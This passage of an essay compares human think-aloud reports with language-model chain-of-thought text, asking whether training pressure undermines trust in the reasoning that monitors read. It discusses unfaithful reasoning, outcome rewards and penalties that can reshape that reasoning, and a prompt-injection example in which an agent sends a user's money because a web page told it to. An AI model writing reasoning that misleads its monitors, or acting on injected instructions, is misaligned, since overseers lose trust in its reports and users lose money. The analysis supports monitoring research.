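# Trained reasoning text and human think-aloud: does optimization pressure break the comparison?

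## What is being compared, and what is the claimed difference?

A think-aloud protocol is a record of what a person says while doing a task, after a researcher has asked them only to voice their thoughts. Psychologists use these records as evidence of how people solve problems. A chain of thought is the text a language model writes before it answers or acts. AI developers and safety researchers read it for a similar purpose, to learn how the model reached its answer and whether it is doing something it should not. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers says that models that use a chain of thought do something at least analogous to human "thinking out loud", where the spoken steps feed back into the reasoning.

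Psychologists have evidence that what people say while thinking aloud matches their thinking. In *Unreliable narrators* (2026), from the Canadian AI institute Amii, Alona Fyshe, a computer scientist and psychologist at the University of Alberta, rejects extending similar trust to what language models write. She holds that in most circumstances we can safely assume that the words of a person thinking aloud match their thoughts, but that we cannot assume the same of a language model.

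One possible reason the two may differ is that training made some of a model's reasoning texts more likely and others less, whereas a participant in a think-aloud study gains nothing by saying one thing rather than another. Any training signal that changes these likelihoods is an optimization pressure, and the dispute is over whether such pressure breaks the comparison with people.

### One sum, two texts

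*Theoretical Implications from Protocol Analysis on Testing and Measurement* (Ericsson, 1987) includes the transcript of a person multiplying 36 × 24 mentally while thinking aloud. The person says "OK", repeats the problem, says "um", and then begins the school method for multiplying in columns, saying "4 times 6 is 24", "4", and "carry the 2". This leads to the first partial product, 144. The same routine with the other digit of 24 gives 720, which the person says twice, and adding the two numbers gives 864. The person never explains any of these steps, so someone who didn't already know column multiplication could not learn it from the transcript.

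A reasoning model might respond to the same sum with something like this (the text is an invented illustration):

> I need to compute 36 × 24. I can split 24 into 20 and 4. 36 × 20 = 720 and 36 × 4 = 144, so the total is 864. Let me check by splitting 36 instead: 30 × 24 = 720 and 6 × 24 = 144, which also gives 864.

The second text reads better. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, attribute this kind of contrast to differences between people and models. People have tightly limited working memory and attention, which causes pauses and unfinished phrases when they talk. A model continues a sequence of text, and it has learned from expert-written solutions to do so coherently. However, polish doesn't show whether a text matches the process behind the answer, so it isn't enough to decide whether to trust the text.

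### What "uninstructed" means

Participants in think-aloud studies are uninstructed only in the sense that the researcher tells them to think aloud but does not tell them what to say, ask them to explain themselves, or reward the words. The handbook *Think aloud method* suggests, for example, asking the subject to "keep talking out loud while solving the problem". It advises against "Tell me what you think", because people may take this as a request for their opinion. If the subject falls silent, the experimenter says only "Keep on talking". If the subject starts to interpret their own thoughts during practice, the experimenter steps in and explains the task again.

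Warm-up practice matters because people, especially students, often expect that they must describe or explain their thoughts to somebody. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, recommend warm-up tasks such as 24 × 36, which is our example with the factors reversed. These tasks let people practise attending to the problem instead. If the researcher had asked for a justification of every step, the person might well have produced something closer to the model's text, which includes "I can split 24 into 20 and 4".

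Ericsson and Simon (1980) had already made this distinction in *Verbal Reports as Data*. In the case they favour, speech follows thinking that is going on anyway and does not affect it. In the other case, an instruction specifies the form and content of the speech, and having to meet those requirements can change the thinking. Psychologists use the term reactivity for changes in thought or performance caused by having to report.

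Under the favoured procedure, there is also nobody to persuade, and no mark or payment depends on whether the speaker says "carry the 2" or "um".

### How a reasoning model comes to write as it does

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts.

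Developers first pretrain the model, adjusting its parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. This text includes textbooks and worked sums, so a pretrained model can already continue "36 × 24" as someone writing about arithmetic would. Developers then fine-tune the model on examples of what they want, such as questions paired with good answers, and usually also train it to give responses that people prefer.

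The model is then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure assigns a reward to each of the model's attempts and an update makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. *Position* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure using the example of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The developers collect many problems whose answers a program can check. For each problem, the model generates several attempts, each consisting of intermediate text followed by an answer. The program checks the answer, and the update then raises or lowers the probability of the whole attempt, including the intermediate text.

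Suppose a model makes eight attempts at 36 × 24, and five end in the correct answer, 864. Training makes those five more likely and the other three less likely. An attempt that reaches 864 by correctly splitting 24 into 20 and 4 gets credit, but so does one that reaches 864 despite a wrong partial product, because the steps aren't graded. A reward that depends only on the final answer or action is called an outcome reward. How its credit is distributed among the individual tokens depends on the learning rule.

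Developers can also shape the reasoning text more directly. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning only, and its intermediate text tended to mix English and Chinese. Kambhampati and colleagues recount that the company added data and filtering steps to reduce the mixing in the released R1. Other developers use a length penalty, a reward that falls as the reasoning or the response grows longer. A developer could also have a person or a program read the reasoning and penalise unwanted content.

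Training does not always push the text towards looking good. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that when a user prompts an ordinary chat model to reason step by step, the resulting text is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of the model's output. During a reasoning model's reinforcement learning, however, the reward affects the chain of thought only through its contribution to the answer. The chain of thought may therefore contain things that training discourages in the output, such as an intent to misbehave. On this view, a trained chain of thought can be more candid than a merely prompted one.

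### Validity, faithfulness and monitorability

Report validity is the degree to which a report matches the process that produced the answer. It differs from correctness. For example, a person who worked out 36 × 24 an hour ago might remember the result, 864, but recite the column method anyway. Every step could be correct, but the report would be invalid because the answer came from memory. Machine-learning researchers call this property faithfulness when they discuss a chain of thought, and Chalmers describes unfaithful chains as inaccurate reflections of internal processes.

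A think-aloud report can also be valid without being complete. The person in Ericsson's transcript gives no hint of how "4 times 6 is 24" came to mind, and probably could not have. Ericsson infers from such a line only that the person was attending to what they reported, so many other processes may have gone unspoken.

A monitor is a person or, often now, a second language model that reads a model's reasoning to judge what the model is doing. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says that language-model monitors commonly review an agent's actions, its chain of thought, or both. An agent is a model that acts on its own through tools such as a web browser. Monitorability is how well a monitor can tell properties of a model's behaviour from what it reads. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines the term slightly more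 broadly to cover any available evidence, with the reasoning text as one source among several.

A text can be useful to a monitor and still be a poor account of the process. For example, an agent with access to its user's bank account might visit a web page where an attacker has planted an instruction to send money. Its reasoning might then contain a sentence that Korbak and colleagues give as an example: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A monitor that reads this can block the payment, even though the sentence doesn't explain why the model treated words on a web page as an order, or what weight, if any, the user's interests had. Conversely, an accurate account of a hundred harmless steps is of little use to a monitor if it leaves out the harmful one.

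### The argument in steps

The case against carrying trust over from people to models runs as follows.

1. Researchers showed that human think-aloud reports are valid under certain conditions.
2. One of those conditions was that nothing selected the words for their effects.
3. Training selects a model's reasoning text.
4. So the human evidence does not transfer to model reasoning by itself.

Step 1 is a claim about psychology, and it depends on whether researchers had good reasons to trust unrewarded reports.

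Step 2 goes somewhat beyond its sources. In their 1998 article, Ericsson and Simon do not list the absence of reward among their conditions. The closest they come is describing cases in which thinking aloud would cause problems. A chess player who voiced their plans during a match would help the opponent, a doctor who voiced every possible diagnosis would often frighten or confuse the patient, and a waiter muttering memory tricks would distract the customers. In each case the words change what the listeners do, and this has consequences for the speaker. Ericsson and Simon therefore advise reproducing the task without those listeners, as Adriaan de Groot did when he gave chess experts positions from unfamiliar games and no opponent. Having no listeners whose reactions matter is similar to having no reward for the words, but someone still has to show that the second condition matters too. The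 natural test is whether human reports change under reward, observation or a demand for justification.

Human speech also has a history of selection, which complicates the contrast between steps 2 and 3. Ericsson and Simon stress that a problem solver's language and skills come from a lifetime of social interaction, and a student who multiplies 24 by 36 aloud may have spent years getting marks for showing the working. A model in everyday use usually receives no reward as it writes; the rewards came earlier, in training. Calling one kind of text "rewarded" and the other "unrewarded" is therefore too simple. It is more defensible to say that training acted repeatedly on the very kind of text in question, whereas the think-aloud procedure includes measures (the plain instruction, the warm-up) to get around people's existing habits. Whether any measure could do as much for a model depends on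 whether training can restore the validity that training removed.

Step 3 is true of any model trained with the reinforcement learning described above, but it groups together different kinds of selection. Selecting for correct answers doesn't necessarily affect a text in the same way as selecting for brevity or for passing a reader's inspection. The step therefore raises three separate questions: whether the reasoning stays informative when only the answer is rewarded, what length penalties remove from it, and what changes when it may be read and penalised.

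The comparison also depends on a chain of thought being a report, which Kambhampati and colleagues doubt. In their view, the text's resemblance to human scratch work, with its "hmm" and "aha", is weak evidence that the model uses it as a person would. If they are right, the conclusion in step 4 follows more directly, because there is no report for the human evidence to support.

Step 4 removes one reason for trusting model reasoning, but it does not show that the reasoning is false. When a person says "Let me check" under think-aloud conditions, the psychological evidence gives us grounds to believe that checking was on their mind. We lack that evidence for the same phrase in the invented model text. The second calculation may have guarded against an error, or the phrase may be there because texts containing it more often ended in right answers. We cannot tell which from the human evidence,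 but we might from evidence about the model. Some of that could come from experiments on the model and some from how it is built. For example, Korbak and colleagues argue that a model of the usual design has to pass any long enough series of reasoning steps through its written text. How far the human evidence still supports trust in the model's reasoning depends on how much of that trust has to rest on evidence about the model instead.

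## Why did researchers trust unrewarded human think-aloud reports?

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists did not trust think-aloud reports. Early psychologists had relied on introspection, in which trained observers described the contents of their own minds. The behaviourists who displaced them held that such descriptions could suggest hypotheses but not confirm them. Ericsson and Simon found this inconsistent, because the same psychologists accepted a participant's "yes" or "no" in a laboratory task as hard data. They argued that a psychologist who records speech needs a theory of how people produce it, just as a physicist who weighs things needs at least a rudimentary theory of the balance. They proposed such a theory in their 1980 article and developed it in the book *Protocol Analysis* (1984, revised 1993).

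### What a person can put into words

The theory distinguishes between two kinds of memory. Long-term memory is large and fairly permanent, but slow to search. Short-term memory holds the few items (perhaps four) that a person is attending to. According to Ericsson and Simon, people who think aloud voice some of what is in short-term memory and cannot voice a step that never reaches it.

Their example is 17 × 45. Someone working this out mentally might hold "45", "17" and "7" in short-term memory, then the carried "3", then the partial product 315, and finally 765. The person could say any of these aloud. But an adult adding 3 and 4 retrieves 7 directly from long-term memory, with no intermediate steps in short-term memory. This is why the person multiplying 36 by 24 could say "carry the 2" but not how "4 times 6 is 24" came to mind. We should expect people to report steps that last a second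 or two, but not how they recognise a face or find a word.

Ericsson and Simon treat an utterance as data, like a reaction time, and ask what process could have produced it, so their theory doesn't require anyone to take the words on trust. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether someone solved a problem by first aiming for an intermediate goal, X. If the researcher asks "Did you use X?", many processes could produce a yes, including a guess about what the researcher wants to hear. But if the person mentions X unprompted while working, and X is relevant to the problem and fits the person's other behaviour, the words are hard to explain unless X was in the person's memory. This is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how implausible the rival explanations are.

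### Three levels of verbalization

How much a report disturbs thinking should depend on what the speaker has to do to produce it. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels.

| Level | What the speaker does | Example | Predicted speed | Predicted effect on thinking and accuracy | What the words are evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Voices information that is already in verbal form | Saying "carry the 2" | Unchanged | None | What the speaker was attending to |
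| 2 | Puts other information, such as an image, into words | Naming a shape in a visual puzzle | Possibly slower | Little or none | What the speaker was attending to, with possible gaps |
| 3 | Selects, infers or explains | Giving a reason for every move | Often slower | Can change both | A mixture of the original thinking and thoughts produced for the report |

Level 3 is different because people often have to attend to something new to explain themselves. Ericsson and Simon (1998) point out that people may also switch to a more orderly method because it is easier to describe. Ericsson (2002) applied the same distinction to verbal overshadowing, an effect in which describing something such as a face makes people worse at recognising it later. Participants in those experiments had to produce prescribed descriptions instead of expressing their thoughts freely.

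The plain instruction, the warm-up and the reminders to keep talking are meant to keep people at Levels 1 and 2. The researcher doesn't ask for reasons, because that would invite a Level 3 report. In *Tell Us What You Really Think*, Byrd, Joseph and colleagues (2023) told participants to "act as if you are alone in the room speaking to yourself", using instructions that Ericsson had helped to develop.

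### Does thinking aloud change the thinking?

Researchers test for reactivity by giving the same task to people who think aloud and to people who work in silence. Ericsson and Simon describe a 1973 experiment by Karpf in which 40 people thought aloud and 20 did not. Participants saw pairs of letters that differed in features such as size, colour and border, and had to work out which feature identified the correct letter. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, but the people thinking aloud took roughly 50% longer. The theory predicts this result for Level 2, since those people had to turn what they saw into words.

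People who think aloud could score the same as people who work silently but use different methods. Allen Newell and Simon therefore compared the steps people took while searching for proofs in logic. Seven people had thought aloud, and 64 people in a separate study at Yale had worked silently. Both groups explored essentially the same parts of the problem about equally often, including the dead ends. Testing conditions weren't identical, but this match covers much more of the process than matching scores would.

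Asking people for reasons improved their performance. In a 1962 experiment by Gagné and Smith, people solved versions of the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. Those who had to state a reason for each move found shorter solutions and later did better on a harder version. Wilder and Harvey then found that people used fewer moves even when they gave their reasons silently to themselves, so the benefit seems to come from having to find reasons rather than from speaking.

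Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?*, tested the distinction on a larger scale. Their meta-analysis pooled 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who reported their thoughts with people who worked silently. Thinking aloud had a correlation of −0.03 with performance, statistically indistinguishable from zero, but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved performance significantly. Both kinds of reporting tended to make people slower.

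Effects in opposite directions can average out to nearly zero when pooled. *The validity of verbal protocols* (Russo, Johnson and Stephens, 1989) had reported a case of this. Its 24 students worked on four tasks: anagrams, mental addition of three three-digit numbers, visual pattern puzzles called Raven's matrices, and choices between gambles. In one gamble problem, a student chose between a 0.32 chance of $6.90 and a 0.54 chance of $4.30. The second is better because it is worth about $2.32 on average, compared with about $2.21 for the first.

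Thinking aloud raised accuracy on the gambles by 20 percentage points and lowered it on the additions by 14. It had no significant effect on accuracy in the other two tasks or across all four combined. The students also took 7% to 44% longer when thinking aloud, depending on the task.

Ericsson and Simon's theory can explain the additions, because they had warned that talking might interrupt the silent rehearsal people need when a task fills short-term memory. It explains the gambles less well, because the information there was already in verbal form and accuracy should not have changed. The matrices looked riskier because people had to put pictures into words, yet accuracy held up. Each of these accuracy figures comes from only six students, who did 45 problems each, so I wouldn't put much weight on any one of them. But Russo and colleagues reasonably concluded that researchers should include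 a silent group instead of using the theory to decide which tasks are safe. They also suspected that students tried harder at the gambles because somebody would hear their mistakes, which would be an effect of being observed rather than of speaking.

*Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger experiment with the Game of 24, in which players must combine four numbers to make 24 using basic arithmetic (for example, 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 = 24). The researchers assigned 640 people to think aloud and 60 to a control group without that instruction. On the same problems, the think-aloud group solved 49% and the control group 53%, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067). The think-aloud group also took longer, averaging 125.1 seconds against 117.7.

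The control group was so small that the study could easily have missed a slight loss of accuracy. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore also checked whether the same problems were hard for both groups, since different problems might have become difficult if talking had pushed people into different methods. They found little sign of this. Success rates on each problem correlated at 0.79 between the two conditions, compared with 0.83 between random halves of the think-aloud group.

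Byrd and colleagues studied 201 people answering trick questions, such as what place you are in after passing the runner in second place (second, though first is tempting). Only their first study, with 99 people, had a silent group. In that study, thinking aloud had no detectable effect on the number of correct or tempting answers, but with about 50 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

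### Do the words match the thinking?

A silent control group cannot show that a report is true. Someone could solve a problem exactly as they would in silence while saying things that have little to do with how they solve it. (Applying the test to a language model raises a further difficulty, because writing the steps may be part of how the model gets its answer.)

Testing the validity of reports directly would require a second record of the same thinking. Russo and colleagues consider the test nearly impossible without one. The available records, such as eye movements and the moves people make in a puzzle, reveal less detail than speech does. Russo and colleagues recorded eye movements, but they used them to enforce the order of the additions and to prompt people's memories afterwards, not to check the think-aloud reports. Researchers have therefore looked for cases where speech overlaps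 with other evidence.

One check on think-aloud reports comes from the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle that Ericsson studied in the 1970s. Ericsson and Simon report that whenever people took back a pair of moves, they also said something negative about the original moves. Response times provide another check. In a 1940 study by Sargent, people who solved anagrams quickly could generally report no intermediate steps, which makes sense if they recognised the word without going through any steps they could attend to.

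Researchers can also work out the possible routes to a solution in advance, a method called task analysis, and compare what people say with those routes. In our multiplication example, someone using the column method should get 144 and 720 before 864, and Ericsson's transcript contains these numbers in this order. The check is more convincing when a task allows many routes, because unrelated talk would be unlikely to fit one of them. Ericsson and Simon report that think-aloud protocols are generally consistent with such analyses. The check works less well for familiar procedures, because people can recite them without having used them.

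Researchers can also test whether people's words predict what they do. In a 1964 conditioning experiment, DeNike asked participants to write down any thoughts they had about the experiment. Ericsson and Simon report that participants' behaviour changed on the trial in which they first wrote down a correct hypothesis about what the experimenter was reinforcing. This timing suggests that the written thoughts were related to the learning.

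Xie, Xiong and Wilson (2025), in *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models*, used language models to predict people's choices between risky options from 44,038 think-aloud transcripts. Their predictions were more accurate than those of classic cognitive models and neural networks. The approach also worked across individuals with only a few examples. These results count against the old suspicion that think-aloud reports are mostly noise. But prediction alone cannot establish that the reports are valid, because a person who says "I'll take the safe one" makes the choice easy to predict without revealing how they made it.

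A more demanding test is whether speech helps identify the process behind a choice. Two people may make the same choices even though one calculates and compares the overall value of each option and the other uses a simple rule. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, studied 72 people who each made 19 choices between risky options. For each person, a language model proposed mathematical models of how they decided. In one condition it was given only the person's earlier choices, and in the other it was also given what they had said. The researchers then measured how well the proposed models fitted ten choices that the language model had not been given.

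Adding the transcripts improved the fit for 59.7% of participants, and the average improvement was statistically significant. For 69.4%, the best model changed to one from a different structural class. The most notable shift was from models that directly compare the values of the two options to models that first combine each option's gains, losses and probabilities into a single value.

I find the improvement in fit more persuasive than the change of class. These searches involve chance, so two searches using only a person's choices might also end in different classes. Xie and colleagues do not report how often this happens, so it is hard to say how much of the 69.4% is due to the transcripts. The better fit suggests that the words carry information about the process, but about four in ten participants showed no improvement.

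### What people leave out

Think-aloud reports are incomplete. Some steps never enter short-term memory, and people don't mention others or forget them before they can report them. The psychologist Karl Duncker, whom Ericsson and Simon quote, called a protocol "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains".

Practice makes some of these gaps worse. As a skill becomes automatic, people stop attending to the intermediate steps and can no longer report them. In a 1935 study, Rees and Israel gave people a long series of anagrams, all scrambled in the same way. People came to favour solutions that fitted the pattern, yet did not report noticing it. But Ericsson and Simon note that experts thinking aloud still voice the planning, evaluation and reasoning that make them better than other people.

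People also tend to fall silent when a task becomes very demanding, which is often when researchers most want to hear from them. Reminders only partly help. In the Game of 24 experiment, software checked every 20 seconds whether participants were speaking enough and prompted them to say more if they weren't. Wurgaft and colleagues still discarded 1,240 of 6,400 trials because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the task.

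These gaps affect how we should read the results of Byrd and colleagues, who wanted to know whether people who avoid the tempting wrong answer do so by reflecting. In their first study, 80.2% of correct answers came with spoken signs of reflection, such as "1st obviously. No actually ... 2nd." The other 19.8% did not, and in the second study this figure was 31.5%. The think-aloud reports therefore helped distinguish two ways of reaching a correct answer, which the answers alone could not do. But a person who says only "2nd" may have reconsidered silently, so some answers may be wrongly classed as unreflective. This makes spoken reflection more reliable evidence than its absence.

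### Nisbett and Wilson's challenge

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. They claimed that when we explain why we did something, we usually report what would plausibly cause such behaviour rather than what we remember of the process. Our explanation may be right, but only because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

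Some of their evidence came from an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, who asked people to take increasingly strong electric shocks. Before the shocks, some participants took a placebo that they believed would cause palpitations, trembling hands and a fluttering stomach. The researchers expected these people to blame the pill for the symptoms of their fear and so tolerate more shock, and they did tolerate four times as much current. But only 3 of the 12 who were interviewed said they had attributed their symptoms to the pill. When asked why he had taken more shock than average, a typical participant said that building radios as a teenager had perhaps got him used to it.

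Another example is a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. After they had been stuck for a while, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they made a pendulum by tying a weight to a cord. Even under persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned his hint. Some participants had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a cue he had shown to be useless. All of these participants credited the useless cue and denied that the real hint had helped. Maier's design resembles the hint test for language models, in which researchers plant a cue in a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it.

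Ericsson and Simon replied that these findings concern a different kind of report. A person thinking aloud says what is on their mind while doing a task. Nisbett and Wilson's participants were mostly answering questions afterwards, when the relevant information might have left short-term memory. Delay matters a lot. When Russo and colleagues asked students to recall their thoughts immediately after solving a pattern puzzle, with only their answer in front of them, the number of statements fell from 17.7 to 4.6 per puzzle.

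Many of the questions also asked for something that had never been in memory. A participant who took more shock than average cannot remember why, because they never compared themselves with people in the other group. They can only speculate, and being asked why tends to encourage that. Ericsson and Simon interpreted Maier's results similarly. The people who didn't recall the hint said the solution had come to them in a single step, while everyone who described more than one step mentioned the hint.

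Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know what they are attending to, feeling and planning to do, as well as the intermediate results of their mental operations. This is roughly what people can report according to the short-term memory theory, so the two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) challenged Nisbett and Wilson's evidence, arguing that their review was selective and that their data did not hold up once one considered how participants respond to cues about what an experimenter expects.

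I think the reply succeeds as a defence of think-aloud reports, but it makes the important concession that a report can accurately describe what was on someone's mind and still omit the main cause of what they did. The people who took the pill might not have mentioned it even if they had been thinking aloud, because the process that changed their behaviour may never have reached their attention. Ericsson and Simon say that we can only speculate about what these people were attending to until someone designs a study to find out.

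### Was the absence of reward ever tested?

Researchers trusted people's reports when they spoke while working and said what they were already attending to, without being asked to explain it or look for particular kinds of thought. The information also had to be in words or easy to put into words, and the task had to leave people enough mental capacity to talk. Researchers had evidence for most of these conditions because they had compared thinking aloud with explaining, and reporting during a task with reporting afterwards.

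Researchers had much less evidence about how reward affects think-aloud reports. In some studies, pay depended on what participants did. Russo and colleagues paid students five cents for each correct answer, and Wurgaft and colleagues ten cents for each problem solved. In the second study by Byrd and colleagues, participants had to provide usable recordings to be paid, which gave them a reason to talk, though not to say anything in particular. None of these studies compared people who were rewarded for what they said with people who were not.

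The closest thing to a test is an experiment by Verplanck and Oskamp, which Verplanck described in 1962. People sorted cards into two piles and stated the rule they were following. The experimenters reinforced correct placements in one condition and correct statements of the rule in the other. When they reinforced placements, people placed 71.8% of the cards correctly but stated a correct or closely related rule on only 48.4% of trials. When they reinforced statements, people stated such a rule on 92.8% of trials but placed only 76.8% of the cards correctly. It looked as though reward could make the rules people stated diverge from how they sorted the cards.

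Ericsson and Simon reject this reading because of a reanalysis by Dulany and O'Connell. There were only two piles, so a guess would be right half the time. If people knew the answer on a fraction *k* of trials and guessed on the rest, they would be right on *k* + (1 − *k*)/2 of them. Setting this equal to 0.718 gives *k* = 43.6%, which is close to the 48.4% of trials on which they stated a suitable rule. In the other condition, the rules were ambiguous when applied to the cards, and people who were told the rules misplaced just as many cards. Dulany and O'Connell also found that people put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials.

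This suggests that rewarding what people say does not automatically make their words differ from their actions. But honesty was easy in this case, because the best way to earn the reward was to work out the correct rule, and somebody who had worked it out had no reason to hide it or to sort the cards differently. The experiment did not test what happens when an accurate report would earn less than an inaccurate one.

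The theory gives us a reason to trust reports less when people are rewarded for what they say. If someone mentions X unprompted, we infer that X was on their mind because we have no other good explanation for the words. If they were rewarded for mentioning X, the reward could explain the words instead. Ericsson and Simon recognised a mild form of this problem when they warned that a leading question may encourage people to guess what the experimenter will accept. Their procedure avoids such questions, but we can't tell from their evidence how much less valid the reports would be if people were rewarded for saying the right thing.

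## What happens to human reports under reward, observation or a demand to justify?

In Verplanck and Oskamp's card-sorting experiment, people earned the reward by stating the right rule, so they had nothing to gain from stating a false one. In an experiment Antonio de Freitas Ribeiro published in 1989, eight preschool children could instead earn more by answering falsely than truthfully.

### Tokens for saying yes

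The children were three to five years old. In each daily session, a child could play with up to three of six toys. A second experimenter, who did not know which toys the child had picked, then showed a photograph of each toy and asked whether the child had played with it. At first, each child got one token at the end, whatever they had answered, and could swap it for a snack. Six of the eight children made no mistakes, and the other two made one or two each.

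Ribeiro then gave a token and some praise for every "yes" and nothing for a "no". A child who had played with three toys could now earn three tokens by telling the truth or six by always saying yes. The two oldest children, Dave and Linda, said yes to everything. Four others made at least one false claim, but most of them soon returned to accurate answers. Of the 51 inaccurate answers in this phase, 49 were false claims to have played with a toy.

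When the children answered in groups of four and could see what the others earned, three more began to claim they had played with all six toys. One of them was Bob, whom Dave had told about an "important secret". Linda urged another girl, Pam, to say she had played with the toys, but Pam kept telling the truth. Pam later told the experimenter that she never had time to play with all the toys like Linda.

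Finally, Ribeiro gave tokens only for accurate answers, whether yes or no. Four of the five children who had been claiming everything became accurate within two sessions, and Linda did so after three. They stayed accurate in a last session, when tokens no longer depended on their answers.

Eight children are too few to estimate what proportion of children would give in to such a reward. But all five who gave in became accurate again when they earned tokens for accuracy instead, even though they still answered in groups after the same long wait. The reward is therefore the best explanation for the false claims.

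However, the interviewer had to know the right answers to reward accuracy. The experimenter who had watched the children play wrote on the back of each photograph which of them had used the toy. Nobody can make such a record of a thought, which is the difficulty Russo and colleagues raised about validating think-aloud reports.

Bob and John had made no false claims while answering alone, so they never learned that false claims would be rewarded. Bob still received more rewards than before because he played with more toys. His answers remained true, but the reward may have changed the behavior they described. *Nonverbal behavior correlated with the shaped verbal behavior of children* describes a similar effect. Researchers used a hand puppet and social approval to shape what children under six said about a pressing game. When the children began to say things like "press and wait", they sometimes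 changed how fast they pressed to match. Such a report might pass a validity check, but we could not learn from it how the child would have played without the approval.

### Mistakes that nobody rewarded

People also make mistakes in reports that earn them nothing. In Critchfield and Perone's (1990) *Verbal Self-Reports of Delayed Matching to Sample by Humans*, undergraduates saw a sample and, after a delay, tried to choose the item that matched it. They earned money for choices that were both correct and fast enough. After each choice, a computer asked "Did you earn points?", and pressing "Yes" or "No" only moved the session on.

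The students' reports were less accurate after choosing under greater time pressure. When the researchers withheld feedback, the faster students had made a correct choice, the more likely they were to say yes. They may have been inferring their success from their speed, which was sensible because slow choices earned nothing. Having to report also caused some reactivity, slowing their choices at the strictest time limit.

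We therefore shouldn't attribute every inaccurate report to reward. Ribeiro's case is convincing because the children's reports were almost always accurate before the reward, and their errors afterward were in the direction that was rewarded.

### Approval in small doses

Everyday approval is usually subtler than a token. According to the behavioranalysishistory wiki page *Greenspoon, Joel*, Greenspoon was a graduate student when "non-directive" therapy was popular, and argued that therapists who said "um-hmm" were reinforcing what their clients did. Greenspoon tested the idea in *The reinforcing effect of two spoken sounds on the frequency of two responses* (1955) by asking people to say words in no particular order while an experimenter said "mmm-hmm" after each plural noun. They came to say more plural nouns than a control group did.

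Other researchers obtained similar results in *Verbal conditioning with "positive" and "positive and negative" reinforcement* (1966). Thirty people in three groups said words for 20 minutes, and the experimenter did not respond for the first five minutes. People who then heard "mmm-hmm" after each noun for a living thing said more such nouns than a control group. Those who heard both "mmm-hmm" and a disapproving "huh-uh" changed faster.

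Psychologists later argued about whether the participants noticed what was happening. *Some observations on the reinforcement of verbal operants* describes Greenspoon's participants as unable to report either the reinforcing sound or the change in their own behaviour. But Greenspoon interviewed people only briefly and set aside the data of those who saw the connection. Dulany argued that others might have had a nearly correct idea that the interview missed. For example, someone who says "rubies", hears "mmm-hmm" and decides to keep listing jewels will say more plural nouns without thinking about plurals, and an interviewer looking for the word "plural" will count them as unaware.

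Brewer (1972) took the sceptical view much further in *Dear Colleague (September 29, 1972)*, a letter to every member of the psychology department at the University of Illinois. It came with a draft chapter titled "There is no convincing evidence for operant or classical conditioning in adult humans". Bulgarella, whose thesis supports the opposite view, suggested that earlier experiments had found little learning without awareness because their stimuli were weak. With stronger stimuli, participants who seemed unaware did about as well on a recall test as those who were aware, and both groups differed from a control group. However, that experiment used classical conditioning rather than rewards for speech, and it too relied on an interview to decide who was aware.

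If approval works only on people who notice it, a plain instruction to think aloud may be enough to stop them from seeking it. If it also works on people who don't notice, even a sincere speaker could be passing on habits shaped by other people's approval. I don't think these experiments settle which is right. They also provide less evidence about validity than Ribeiro's does, because a plural noun doesn't report anything, so it cannot be a false report.

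### Wanting to be a good subject

A participant may want to please the experimenter even if the experimenter says nothing. Orne (1962), in *On the social psychology of the psychological experiment*, argued that participants try to work out what a study is meant to show and then help to show it. Orne used the term "demand characteristics" for the cues that convey the hypothesis, which include campus rumours, the laboratory and the procedure.

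Orne's informal trials, with three or four people in each group, show how far this willingness can go. An assistant gave participants about 2,000 sheets of random digits, each requiring 224 additions, and told them to keep working. After five and a half hours, the experimenter gave up. Other participants had to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces before starting the next, and they too tended to continue for hours. When asked later, they said they had taken the task for an endurance test or something similar.

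A more formal experiment concerned sensory deprivation, in which researchers cut people off from sights and sounds. Participants spent four hours alone in a well-lit room with comfortable chairs, ice water and a sandwich, so they experienced little deprivation. One group had signed release forms and had a red panic button. The ten people in the other group had no button and believed they were controls. The groups differed in the direction Orne had predicted from cues alone on 13 of 14 measures, but only six differences were significant, even at a lenient 10% level.

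Demand characteristics can also distort what people say about an experiment afterwards. Participants know that a researcher may discard their data if they have guessed too much about its purpose, and the researcher doesn't want to lose the data either. Orne called the result a "pact of ignorance", in which neither pursues the question. This is a reason to be wary of the interviews that Greenspoon and Bulgarella relied on. In an earlier study, Orne found that whether people had perceived the hypothesis predicted their performance better than their own statements about what they had done.

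Stronger pressure doesn't always produce more distortion. Orne suspected that cues work best when they aren't obvious, because students who fully realize what the experimenter expects tend to "lean over backwards to be honest". Orne also cited work by Robert Rosenthal, who found that experimenters biased their results much less when he paid them for "good results". Dave and Linda didn't react against their reward in this way, but they were small children and the reward was a snack.

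Think-aloud instructions avoid some of these cues because they don't tell people what to say, but Orne held that no experiment is free of demand characteristics. The people in Ericsson and Simon's evidence were therefore under some pressure, though the researchers had kept it low and had not aimed it at any particular content.

### Expecting to justify oneself

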